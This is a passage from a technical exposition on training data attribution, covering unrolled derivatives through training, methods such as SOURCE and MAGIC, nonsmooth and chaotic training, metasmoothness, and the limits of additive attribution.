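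If $h_k$ is the update at step $k$, a run of $T$ steps is the composition

$$A = h_{T-1}\circ\cdots\circ h_1\circ h_0.$$

Even a single stage of training is a pipeline of thousands of small stages. If every update is smooth, the chain rule carries the effect of a training example's weight from the step that used it to the end of the run.

### The response recursion

In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step averages the gradients of a batch of $B$ examples and moves against that average, at a learning rate $\eta_k$:

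$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{j\in\text{batch }k} w_j\nabla_\theta\ell(z_j;\theta_k).$$

Let $r_k=\partial\theta_k/\partial w_i$ be the response of the parameters at step $k$ to the weight of example $i$. Differentiating the update gives

$$r_{k+1}=(I-\eta_kH_k)\,r_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\theta_k),\qquad r_0=0.$$

Here $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss at $\theta_k$, and $\delta_k$ is the number of times example $i$ appears in the batch. The last term is the example's direct effect on the step, which is zero unless the batch contains the example. The factor $I-\eta_kH_k$ describes how the step changes the example's earlier effects. A small displacement of the parameters changes the next gradient, and in a direction of positive curvature that change pushes the parameters back.

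The recursion contains no inverse and does not require convergence or a unique minimum. Negative curvature does not cause a sign error either. In the earlier example with output $\theta^2$ and target 1, the implicit formula at $\theta=0.5$ predicted a move in the wrong direction. With $\eta=0.1$, the recursion multiplies the old response by 1.05 and adds $+0.075$, a move towards the target.

Fitting $\theta$ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how much the stopping time can matter. The loss is half the squared error, and gradient descent runs on all four numbers from $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. The table gives the change in $\theta$ from removing the number 3, which here means setting its weight to zero at every step.

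| Steps | $\theta$ | Implicit prediction | Unrolled prediction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.313 | −0.359 |
| 3 | 3.5 | +0.125 | −0.156 | −0.225 |
| 5 | 3.875 | +0.219 | +0.086 | +0.045 |
| Very many | 4 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.333 |

Early in the run, the 3 pulls $\theta$ up from zero, so removing it leaves $\theta$ lower. Near the end, the 3 holds $\theta$ below the mean of the other numbers, so removing it leaves $\theta$ higher. The implicit formula uses the 3's gradient only at the stopping point. After two steps that gradient is zero, even though the 3 has helped move $\theta$ at each step. The unrolled derivative has the right sign in every row, and its remaining error comes from the linear approximation.

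Developers train most language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain SGD. These optimizers keep running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and use them to compute the updates. The recursion still works if it tracks the response of the whole optimizer state, including these averages. Leaving them out makes the predictions much less accurate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with AdamW, removed single examples from the one step that used them, and retrained. For GPT-2 at one learning rate, the SGD formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the actual effects, while a version that follows AdamW's updates reached 0.73. For a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters, the best correlations were 0.33 and 0.67.

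### Forward and backward accumulation

There are two ways to evaluate the recursion. Forward accumulation runs it as written, alongside training. It never has to form the Hessian, because multiplying a Hessian by a vector takes only about as much computation as a few gradients. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the running time grows in proportion to the length of the training run, while the memory required stays constant. The result is the response of all the parameters to one example, or to one fixed group, and it can be used for any measurement. But each example requires its own calculation, so covering 50,000 training examples individually takes 50,000 of them.

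Backward accumulation starts from the measurement instead. Set $u_T=\nabla\phi(\theta_T)$ and go through the steps in reverse:

$$u_k=(I-\eta_kH_k)\,u_{k+1}.$$

The vector $u_{k+1}$ gives the sensitivity of the measurement to the parameters just after step $k$. At that step, each example in the batch adds

$$-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\theta_k)^\top u_{k+1}$$

to its influence. One backward pass therefore scores every training example, but only for one measurement. Since attribution usually involves many examples and few measurements, backward accumulation is the natural choice.

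Differentiating through the training run is difficult because of memory, since the backward pass needs the parameters of every step, starting with the last. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that applying standard automatic differentiation to a whole run would take terabytes even for a small digit classifier, because it stores the intermediate results of every operation. Storing only the optimizer state at each step takes far less memory, but still too much for a large model. One can't reliably recover each state from the next by running training backwards, because even plain SGD is not reversible in general and rounding errors build up.

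Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, recomputes states instead of storing them all. It can do this because training with fixed random choices can resume from any saved state and reproduce exactly what followed. REPLAY splits the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, splits it in the same way, and repeats this on the last part until it holds a short stretch of consecutive states. It runs the backward pass through that stretch, deletes those states, and moves to the preceding stretch.

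For a run of $T$ steps, this requires storing about $k\log_kT$ states and doing the equivalent of $1+\log_kT$ training runs, plus the differentiation itself. With 1,024 steps, $k=2$ requires about 20 stored states and 11 runs, while $k=32$ requires about 64 states and 3 runs. *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), adds a scheme whose computation grows only in proportion to $T$ and whose disk use grows with $\sqrt T$.

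### The link to the inverse Hessian

The unrolled and implicit derivatives are closely related, and a case with constant curvature makes the relation exact. Suppose that every batch is the full dataset, the learning rate is $\eta$, the curvature in some direction is always $\sigma$, and the example's gradient in that direction is always $g$. After $K$ steps, the recursion gives

$$r_K=-\frac{g}{n}\,\eta\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta\sigma)^j=-\frac{g}{n}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}\approx-\frac{g}{n}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

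The approximation is good when $\eta\sigma$ is small. The implicit derivative has $1/\sigma$ in place of the last fraction. With $\eta K=10$, the factors are:

| Curvature $\sigma$ | Undamped inverse, $1/\sigma$ | Unrolled, $(1-e^{-10\sigma})/\sigma$ | Damped inverse, $1/(\sigma+0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 | 10 |

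In a direction of high curvature, the restoring pull of the loss soon balances the push from the example, and the response settles at the implicit value. In a nearly flat direction there is hardly any restoring pull, so the pushes add up to $\eta K$ times the gradient after $K$ steps. A response of 100 would require a much longer run.

With damping $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, the damped factor has the same two limits as the unrolled factor, $1/\sigma$ for high curvature and $\eta K$ for zero curvature, and in between it is at most about 23% smaller. Bae and colleagues derived this correspondence in 2024 work on unrolling. It explains damping, which people usually tune by hand in the classical formula, as the effect of stopping a run before it has had time to respond fully in flat directions. The same algebra applies to the iterative solvers in the previous section, where stopping early also acted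 as damping.

The recursion also accounts for when an example appears in training, which the implicit derivative cannot do. If $\eta=0.1$ and an example appears in a batch 50 steps before the end, 0.5% of its effect survives in a direction of curvature 1, compared with 95% in a direction of curvature 0.01.

### SOURCE

According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling by 2024 had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, uses the constant-curvature formula to approximate the unrolled derivative from a few saved checkpoints. It estimates the average response over random batch orders, not the response of one particular run.

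SOURCE divides training into a few segments and makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is stationarity: within a segment, the average Hessian, the average gradient of each example and the learning rate stay constant. The second is independence: Hessians and gradients at different steps are treated as statistically unrelated, although neighbouring steps have nearly the same parameters. With $\bar H_\ell$, $\bar g_\ell$ and $\bar\eta_\ell$ for the averages in segment $\ell$ and $K_\ell$ for its number of steps, the example's response at the end of that segment is

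$$\bar r_\ell=-\frac1n\left(I-e^{-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell}\right)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell.$$

Each later segment $m$ multiplies this response by $e^{-\bar\eta_mK_m\bar H_m}$, which removes most of it in directions of high curvature and leaves it almost intact in flat ones. The total response is the sum of the contributions from all segments. With a single segment, the result is close to a damped influence function, except that it uses averages over the run instead of the final parameters.

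To make the matrix functions practical to compute, Bae and colleagues use the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature, whose eigenvectors are available explicitly. They usually used six checkpoints and three segments. The method then takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same approximation, because it computes the curvature and the training gradients at every checkpoint.

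The tests of SOURCE covered tabular regression, image and text classification, and language modeling with GPT-2, in models of 560,000 to 120 million parameters. For each of 100 random subsets of the data, models were retrained between 5 and 100 times with different seeds and the results were averaged, so the tests measured how well each method predicted the average outcome across runs. When every method had access to only one training run, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn. TracIn adds up dot products of gradients at several checkpoints and uses no curvature. Averaging over ten training runs improved most methods, and SOURCE then had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. Even on CIFAR-10, it was the best at finding images whose removal made a network misclassify a given test image.

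The advantage was clearest where the implicit derivative is least justified. Bae and colleagues corrupted or relabelled 30% of the data in two datasets and trained for only three passes to avoid fitting the errors. Influence functions did worse than TracIn in this setting, although they had done better in the other experiments. SOURCE did best, and a single run of it typically beat the other methods' averages over ten runs. Like all the other methods, though, it was much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

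These results show that following the course of training helps, even when it is done crudely. They don't show how much accuracy SOURCE loses through its assumptions, because none of the models in the comparison had an exact unrolled derivative to compare against.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom supplied that reference with MAGIC, which applies REPLAY to the data weights. It fixes the initial parameters, the data order and all other random choices, trains the model once, and runs the backward pass described above through every update. The result is the exact derivative of this run, up to rounding error, so MAGIC addresses the single-run question. It also requires training to be smooth in the data weights, which sometimes means changing the training procedure.

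Ilyas and Engstrom tested it in three settings: a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. They fine-tuned Gemma on about 300,000 instructions and answers using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. In each setting they removed random subsets of the data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the loss on individual test examples with the linear prediction.

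With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the better of the two baselines (TRAK and EK-FAC). On Gemma, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the baselines did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the baselines' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

Quirke and colleagues independently implemented MAGIC and repeated the GPT-2 experiment with 400 retrained models and 50 test passages. These are their scores:

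| Method | How it treats the training run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates every update | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Averages over segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the final parameters only | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final parameters and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

All four methods make predictions by scoring individual examples and adding up the scores. With the right scores, an additive prediction is nearly perfect in this setting, so the additive form cannot explain the weaker methods' errors. For small random removals in these runs, the derivative exists and predicts the results of retraining well. The methods that use less compute fail because they do not calculate that derivative accurately.

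The comparison is somewhat unfair to methods such as SOURCE, which are designed to estimate an average over runs. A score of 0.39 here is consistent with SOURCE's better ranking in tests that average over seeds.

Removing random subsets is also an easier test than removing the examples that matter most. Quirke and colleagues tried the harder case. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from biology texts, and used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This confirms that MAGIC found influential tokens, but not that it predicted the size of their joint effect.

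Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions got worse in all three settings as the share of data removed rose from 1% to 20%, which they attribute to the curvature of the model's output as a function of the data weights. The rate of decline depends on the task. Chen and colleagues computed exact derivatives for 500 test images in each of ten CIFAR-10 runs, and found an average LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the score was above 0.99 at both percentages. Fine-tuning changes a model less than training from scratch does, which may keep it closer to the region where the approximation holds.

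### The cost of many measurements

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every measurement, and in practice each pass takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. For a single test image on CIFAR-10, this took about 15 minutes on one GPU, and Ilyas and Engstrom describe TRAK and EK-FAC as 20 to 100 times slower. But those methods do most of their computation once, and further measurements then need little more. With MAGIC, 500 measurements take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

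Chen and colleagues reduce this number by combining measurements. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several measurements' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influences. Their two algorithms choose a limited number of such combinations, and approximate the influences on each measurement by the closest combination of the results. (Finding the closest one takes an additional forward pass each time.) One algorithm, MAGE, tries to make the total squared error in the influences small. The other, SPELL, aims for a high LDS. With 500 measurements and 1% of the data removed, SPELL's scores were:

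| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL beat the other methods with the same budget, but with a fifth of the passes it gets only about half of the exact method's score. The influences on different measurements apparently have too little in common for a few combinations to represent them all. A small squared error also doesn't guarantee good predictions. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE's relative error was only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34. Measurements with very large influences dominate the squared error, whereas the LDS counts every measurement equally.

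The AdamW method of Deng and colleagues approximates each training step but keeps the actual sequence of steps. It builds on earlier work that estimates each batch's Hessian from the gradients of individual examples and separates the part of the calculation that depends on the training example from the part that depends on the measurement. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, compared it with MAGIC on GPT-2, using trajectories of only 16 steps. They removed 50 passages one at a time and measured the effect on 64 others. The approximate method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the actual effects, and MAGIC's had 0.833, a negligible difference. The approximate method was also faster. So a faster approximation can work if it follows the actual training run and accounts for the optimizer used, at least when the run is very short.

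In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) argues that additive predictions become unreliable after enough deletions, especially of closely related examples, and that extra computation cannot fix this. Gunn proposes approximating the higher-order terms of the Taylor series in addition to the first derivative, including the interactions between examples.

Storing those terms directly is impossible, since $n$ examples have about $n^2$ second derivatives and $n^3$ third ones. Instead, Gunn lowers all the data weights at once by $z\psi$, where $\psi$ is a random direction, and represents every number in the training run as a short polynomial in $z$. At the end, the coefficient of $z^r$ is a random projection of all the $r$-th derivatives. Repeating this for many random directions gives a summary for estimating the effect of deleting any small set of examples. The calculation runs forward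 through training, so it doesn't require knowing the measurement in advance.

Gunn proves that the method can make the error as small as desired if the training process is "stable", meaning that the terms of the Taylor series shrink fast enough as their order rises. For an error of $\varepsilon$, both the computation and the storage grow roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. An error of 0.1 would therefore multiply the computation needed for training by about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The evidence that real training is stable comes from small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model, so it is unknown whether the method would work for a large one.

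### Long runs

The successes so far come from fine-tuning and fairly short training runs. Deng and colleagues examined how the error of their AdamW method grows as it follows a perturbation over more steps. The linear approximation adds a small error at each step, and later steps carry it forward, so predictions were less accurate for examples used early in the run. Large learning rates also reduced accuracy. In a small digit classifier, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.79 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 0.21 at $10^{-3}$. Part of this error may come from the approximate Hessians rather than the linear approximation.

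Lee and colleagues used the exact derivative, so their experiment avoids this ambiguity. They trained an 86-million-parameter language model from scratch for 30,518 steps and ran MAGIC over the whole run. The vector that the backward pass carries grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of at least $10^{52}$ over the run. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above about $10^{38}$, and almost 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined.

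This kind of growth occurs in the recursion when the factors $I-\eta_kH_k$ stretch some directions instead of shrinking them, as they do where the curvature is negative. Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the vector during the backward pass, which made every score finite without changing training. The scores still had almost no predictive value. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and with only 12 retrained subsets each, neither was distinguishable from chance.

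The same method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained a 152-million-parameter model for 100 more steps from each of four checkpoints and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three of them. A dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same subsets. In the smaller model, the LDS of the exact derivative fell to −0.08 with a window of 400 steps. The longer windows also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause.

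## Where training is not smooth

An exact derivative can fail to predict the effect of removing data, as happened over Lee and colleagues' long training run. The usual explanation, that training was not smooth in the data weights, can refer to two different problems. Training may have kinks, where no derivative exists. Or the derivative may exist everywhere but change so quickly that it is accurate only for changes far smaller than removing an example. The second problem can occur even in a network with no kinks.

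### Kinks

Most kinks in neural networks come from the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{relu}(x)=\max(0,x)$, which many networks apply to the output of each layer. Its slope is 0 for negative $x$, 1 for positive $x$, and undefined at zero. Software still has to return a number there, usually 0.

This choice can give a wrong chain rule. The function $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, so its slope is 1. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program, returns

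$$\mathrm{relu}'(0)+\mathrm{relu}'(0)=0$$

at $x=0$. Choosing a different number doesn't solve the problem. If the software returned $c$ at the kink, this function would get the slope $2c$, which is correct only for $c=\tfrac12$. But $\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x))$ is the same function as $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, and at zero it would get the slope $c^2=\tfrac14$ instead of $\tfrac12$. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, wrote the rectified linear unit in three equivalent ways in TensorFlow, a standard software library, and got slopes of 0, 1 and ½ at zero. The result depends on the program as well as on the function it computes.

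One-sided derivatives would give the right answer. At zero, a small change $h$ in the input changes the output of a rectified linear unit by $\max(0,h)$, and $\max(0,h)-\max(0,-h)=h$. Automatic differentiation gives the wrong answer because it multiplies $h$ by a single number, even though the unit's slope is different on each side of zero.

The error occurs only when $x$ is exactly zero. Bolte and Pauwels prove that, for programs built from the usual operations, the computed derivative equals the true gradient except on a set of zero volume. They also show that stochastic gradient descent from a random start avoids, with probability 1, the points where a false slope of zero could trap it. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so exact zeros are somewhat less rare in practice.

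### Conservative gradients

Being correct almost everywhere is not quite enough for a chain rule, because a curve can run along a kink. For example, $|x-y|$ has a kink wherever $x=y$, and the curve $(t,t)$ never leaves it. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, deal with this by assigning each point $x$ a set $D(x)$ of permissible gradients. Apart from some technical conditions, $D$ is a conservative field for $f$ if, along every curve $\gamma$ that has a velocity at almost all times and is the integral of that velocity,

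$$\frac{d}{dt}f(\gamma(t)) = v^\top\dot\gamma(t)\qquad\text{for every } v\in D(\gamma(t)),\text{ at almost every } t.$$

In the program for $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, the set at zero can be $\{0,1,2\}$. The wrong values, 0 and 2, never matter because a curve that crosses zero spends no time there, and a curve that rests at zero has no velocity. For $|x-y|$, the permissible gradients on the kink are multiples of $(1,-1)$, which are perpendicular to the curve's velocity, $(1,1)$, so they all correctly give a rate of zero.

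The older Clarke subdifferential contains the limits of nearby gradients and their averages. Lewis and Tian (2021), in *The structure of conservative gradient fields*, point out that it does not adequately describe automatic differentiation. For $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ at $x=0$, it contains only 1, but the software returns 0. Conservative fields can include such values and still obey a chain rule, because multiplying the fields of two maps gives a conservative field for their composition. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) describes this as a rigorous justification for automatic differentiation in a broad class of problems with kinks.

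For attribution, the relevant curve is the straight line along which an example's weight falls from 1 to 0. If the measurement, as a function of the data weights, has a conservative field, integrating the computed derivative along this line gives the exact effect of removing the example. However, the theory only covers locally Lipschitz functions. Near any point, the output of such a function changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, so the output cannot jump.

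Training a network of rectified linear units can violate this condition. Each training step uses the network's gradient, and the slope of a rectified linear unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, so the training update can jump too. Suppose a model outputs $\mathrm{relu}(\theta)$ and $\theta$ starts at $-0.05$. In the first step, an example with weight $w$ adds $0.1w$ to $\theta$. All later steps fit the output to a target of 1 under squared error. With $w=1$, $\theta$ becomes 0.05 and the later steps take it to 1. With $w=0$, $\theta$ stays at $-0.05$, where the slope is zero, so the later steps never move it. Removing the example therefore lowers the final output from 1 to 0. But after long training, the derivative of the final output with respect to $w$ is practically zero at $w=1$ and at almost every other weight, because the whole change happens in a jump at $w=0.5$. Integrating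 the derivative over all the weights would also miss the jump.

In a real network, a single unit's response to one example is a small part of a batch's gradient, so most of these jumps are small. Networks with smooth activation functions avoid the kinks and the jumps if the other operations in training are smooth too. GPT-2, for example, uses a smoothed version of the rectified linear unit.

### Implicit differentiation with kinks

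The implicit derivative also has a version for problems with kinks. Bolte, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization*, consider a solution $\theta(w)$ of an equation $F(w,\theta)=0$, where $F$ is locally Lipschitz and has a conservative field. Each element of that field consists of a matrix $A$ of derivatives in $w$ and a matrix $B$ of derivatives in $\theta$. If every such $B$ is invertible, the matrices

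$$-B^{-1}A$$

form a conservative field for the solution. This is the usual formula, with a set of possible Hessians in place of one.

For example, let a training loss have its minimum at 0, with curvature 1 to the left and 3 to the right. Add an example with loss $\theta$ and weight $s$. Positive $s$ moves the minimum left to $-s$, and negative $s$ moves it right to $-s/3$. The possible curvatures at the minimum range from 1 to 3, so the formula gives influences from $-1$ to $-\tfrac13$. The correct rate is $-1$ for adding weight and $-\tfrac13$ for removing it. A program that uses a curvature of 1 would overestimate the effect of removing weight by a factor of three.

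The invertibility condition is essential. If the curvature were $-1$ on the left and 1 on the right, the set would include 0, and the equation would become $s+|\theta|=0$, which has two solutions for negative $s$ and none for positive $s$. Bolte and colleagues show that gradient methods can behave very erratically when the condition fails. When the condition holds, they apply the theorem to problems such as tuning the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

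For influence functions, $F$ is the gradient of the training loss. In a network of rectified linear units, that gradient can jump, so the theorem does not apply in general. Even with smooth activations, flat directions would make some of the matrices impossible to invert.

### When a derivative covers too short a distance

With smooth activations and a smooth optimizer, the unrolled derivative exists after any finite number of steps, but it can still be useless. In the response recursion, each step multiplies an earlier perturbation by $1-\eta\sigma$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the curvature. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = -0.5$, the factor is 1.05, so 200 steps multiply the perturbation by $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

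Such growth cannot continue forever, because the parameters soon reach a region with different curvature. For example, the loss $\tfrac18(\theta^2-1)^2$ has minima at $-1$ and $1$ and a maximum at 0, where the curvature is $-0.5$. Gradient descent that starts at 0 never moves. The table shows the effect of shifting the starting point slightly and then training for 200 steps.

| Shift at the start | Predicted shift at the end | Actual shift |
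|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.173 | 0.170 |
| 0.0001 | 1.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 17.3 | 1.00 |

The derivative is exact and the same in every row, but its prediction is good only for very small shifts. At this learning rate, an example with a gradient of 1 in a batch of 100 contributes 0.001 to a step, so removing it from the first batch corresponds to the last row.

The derivative can also be much too small. If training starts at 0.0005, it ends close to 1, where the loss curves upwards and earlier perturbations have begun to shrink. For a shift of $-0.001$ at the start, the derivative predicts a final change of about $-0.02$. The actual change is about $-1.99$, because training now ends near the other minimum. A user could not detect this error from the size of the derivative.

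### Experiments on chaotic training

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in robot simulation, molecular dynamics and optimization. In all three, the derivative tends to grow exponentially with the number of steps if the matrices for the individual steps typically have eigenvalues larger than 1.

In the experiment closest to data attribution, one network computed the training updates for another, a small classifier of handwritten digits. Metz and colleagues fixed all randomness and plotted the classifier's average loss during training against a change in the first network's parameters. The curve was smooth for short runs but had both smooth and very jagged stretches for long runs. They chose this case out of ten to illustrate the problem, and many other directions gave smooth curves.

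Averaging the loss over small random changes in the parameters produced a smooth curve, but at some parameter values the variance of the individual derivatives still grew exponentially with the length of the run. The average outcome over many seeds may likewise respond smoothly to the data, but if the single-run derivatives vary enormously, averaging a practical number of them will not reveal that response. In such cases Metz and colleagues recommend estimating the slope from the outcomes of perturbed runs, without differentiating through them. Datamodels are similar in that researchers fit them to the results of retraining.

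Limiting the derivative's size, as Lee and colleagues did, introduces bias. Metz and colleagues found no limit that let them train a simulated walking robot this way.

More recently, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how sensitive ordinary training is to small changes in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, slightly changed the copy's parameters, and trained both on identical batches. They then evaluated the training loss along the straight line between the two final networks. A rise in the loss along this line, called a barrier, means that the networks have reached different basins.

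For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, changing the weights at the start of training by only 0.01% of their initial scale produced a large barrier, and changing even a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, only very large changes, around 10% of the initial scale, produced a barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports an early chaotic phase followed by a stable one.

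The distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially, so the example with a factor of 1.05 per step is too simple a model of a whole run. The derivative may still predict the effect of a perturbation poorly. If the response were linear, a perturbation ten times smaller would leave the networks ten times closer together, but Kwok and colleagues found that the growth curves for perturbations of different sizes were almost indistinguishable. Most of these perturbations were apparently too large for a linear approximation.

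Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower initial increase of the learning rate made training more stable, while the Adam optimizer and weight decay made it less stable. Combining a wide, shallow network with a slower learning-rate increase helped further but did not remove the sensitivity at the start of training. Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialized ones, which fits MAGIC's high scores in fine-tuning. But on two language tasks, the BERT model with the longest pretraining had the largest barriers after fine-tuning.

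### Metasmoothness

Engstrom and colleagues encountered the same problem when they differentiated through standard training routines and often got infinite values. They wanted a way to tell in advance whether a routine would give useful derivatives. In optimization theory, a function $f$ is smooth if its gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. To test this for training, they run it three times. With $z$ for the training setup, $v$ for a direction of change and $h$ for a small step, the metasmoothness of $f$ is

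$$S=\frac{\big|f(z+2hv)-2f(z+hv)+f(z)\big|}{h^2}.$$

This is the change between two successive slopes, divided by the step, so a smaller value means smoother training. Computing it requires no derivatives, so numerical errors in differentiation cannot affect it.

The number is hard to interpret, however, and it depends on the measurement. Engstrom and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the trained parameters. For each parameter $j$, they check whether it moves in the same direction in both steps. Let $a_j$ be 1 if it does and $-1$ if it reverses, and let $d_j$ be the size of its total change over the two steps. The empirical metasmoothness is

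$$\hat S=\frac{\sum_j d_j\,a_j}{\sum_j d_j}.$$

$\hat S$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and a higher value means smoother training. Suppose that over three runs one parameter takes the values 0, 1, 2, a second takes 0, 0.5, 0.2, and a third takes 0, −1, −1.8. The second parameter reverses direction, but its total change is only 0.2, so $\hat S=(2-0.2+1.8)/4=0.9$.

This test is rough because it counts a parameter that moves by 1 and then by 100 as perfectly consistent, and each test covers only one direction from one starting point. Even so, metasmoothness strongly predicted how well Engstrom and colleagues could raise a CIFAR-10 classifier's validation loss by using derivatives to alter its training images.

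Standard training routines did badly on this test. Larger batches, wider networks and scaling down the network's final output all helped. So did placing batch normalization, which standardizes a layer's values across the batch, before the activation function instead of after it. In their smooth setup, Engstrom and colleagues also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging, the only one of these changes that removes kinks directly. The smoothest routines were almost as accurate as the best ones.

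With these changes, the derivative describes a modified training procedure, not the one that produced the original model, which is a drawback for attribution. One experiment gives indirect evidence that some of the information also applies to ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues used derivatives through a smooth training routine to alter 2.5% of the training images to make the classifier less accurate. The altered images reduced the smooth model's accuracy from about 92% to 78% and a standard model's from 92.8% to 82.6%. This doesn't show that the scores of individual examples would agree between the two procedures.

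### The limit on additive attribution

Ilyas and Engstrom require smooth training for MAGIC because a linear prediction works only if the effect of a weight change roughly doubles when the change doubles. They add that without smoothness no additive method can work well, whatever derivative it uses. They cite *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) for this claim.

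Saunshi and colleagues consider random training sets that include each example independently with probability $p$. They write the measurement as a sum of a constant, a term for each example, a term for each pair, and so on for larger groups. The terms are chosen to be uncorrelated. An additive prediction can match the constant and the single-example terms but none of the others. If $\hat f_S$ is the coefficient of the term for group $S$, the smallest mean squared error that any additive prediction can reach is therefore

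$$\sum_{|S|\ge2}\hat f_S^{\,2}.$$

Suppose that two documents state the same fact and the model learns it if the training set contains at least one of them. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when a document is present and $-1$ when it is absent, with $p=\tfrac12$. The outcome, 1 or 0, equals

$$f=\tfrac34+\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac14x_2-\tfrac14x_1x_2.$$

The variance is $3/16$, of which the pair term contributes $1/16$, so even the best additive prediction misses a third of it. If the model instead learned the fact only when exactly one of the two documents was present, the single-example terms would be zero and no additive prediction would be better than a constant.

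Chaotic training would be worse still. If any change to the training set produced an effectively unrelated result, then with $n$ examples and $p=\tfrac12$, the variance would on average be spread equally over all $2^n-1$ non-constant terms, of which only $n$ concern single examples. With 20 examples, those terms would account for about 0.002% of the variance, so an additive method could capture almost none of it, however much computation it used.

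The theorem limits additive predictions, but it does not show that real training has large interaction terms. Saunshi and colleagues estimated these terms for 1,000 test examples by comparing networks trained on overlapping subsets. For almost half of the examples, the interaction terms made up less than 10% of the total. However, this total includes the square of the average score, so an example with a large, nearly constant score looks easy to predict even if its small variations are not additive. This may partly explain why the fit appeared worst near the decision boundary, where the average score is close to zero. Saunshi and colleagues also averaged over training randomness, so their results are weak evidence about single runs.

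Interactions can come from the choice of measurement as well as from training. Suppose a model classifies a test image correctly if its training set contains at least 6 of 11 related images, and each is present with probability 0.9. Removing one image lowers the chance of a correct answer by only 0.0013 on average, so the eleven effects add up to 0.015, but removing all eleven images lowers the chance by almost 1. In a version with a gradual threshold, Saunshi and colleagues show that the log-odds are exactly additive even though the probability is not. The linear datamodeling score can miss this difference because it depends only on ranks, and probabilities and their log-odds have the same rank order.

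### Starting from a partly trained model

When a training routine is not smooth enough, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training the model for a few hundred steps, treating the result as the initial state, and computing the derivative only for the training that follows. They found that this was enough to make training smooth. This is consistent with experiments by Kwok and colleagues, in which most of the sensitivity disappeared very early in training.

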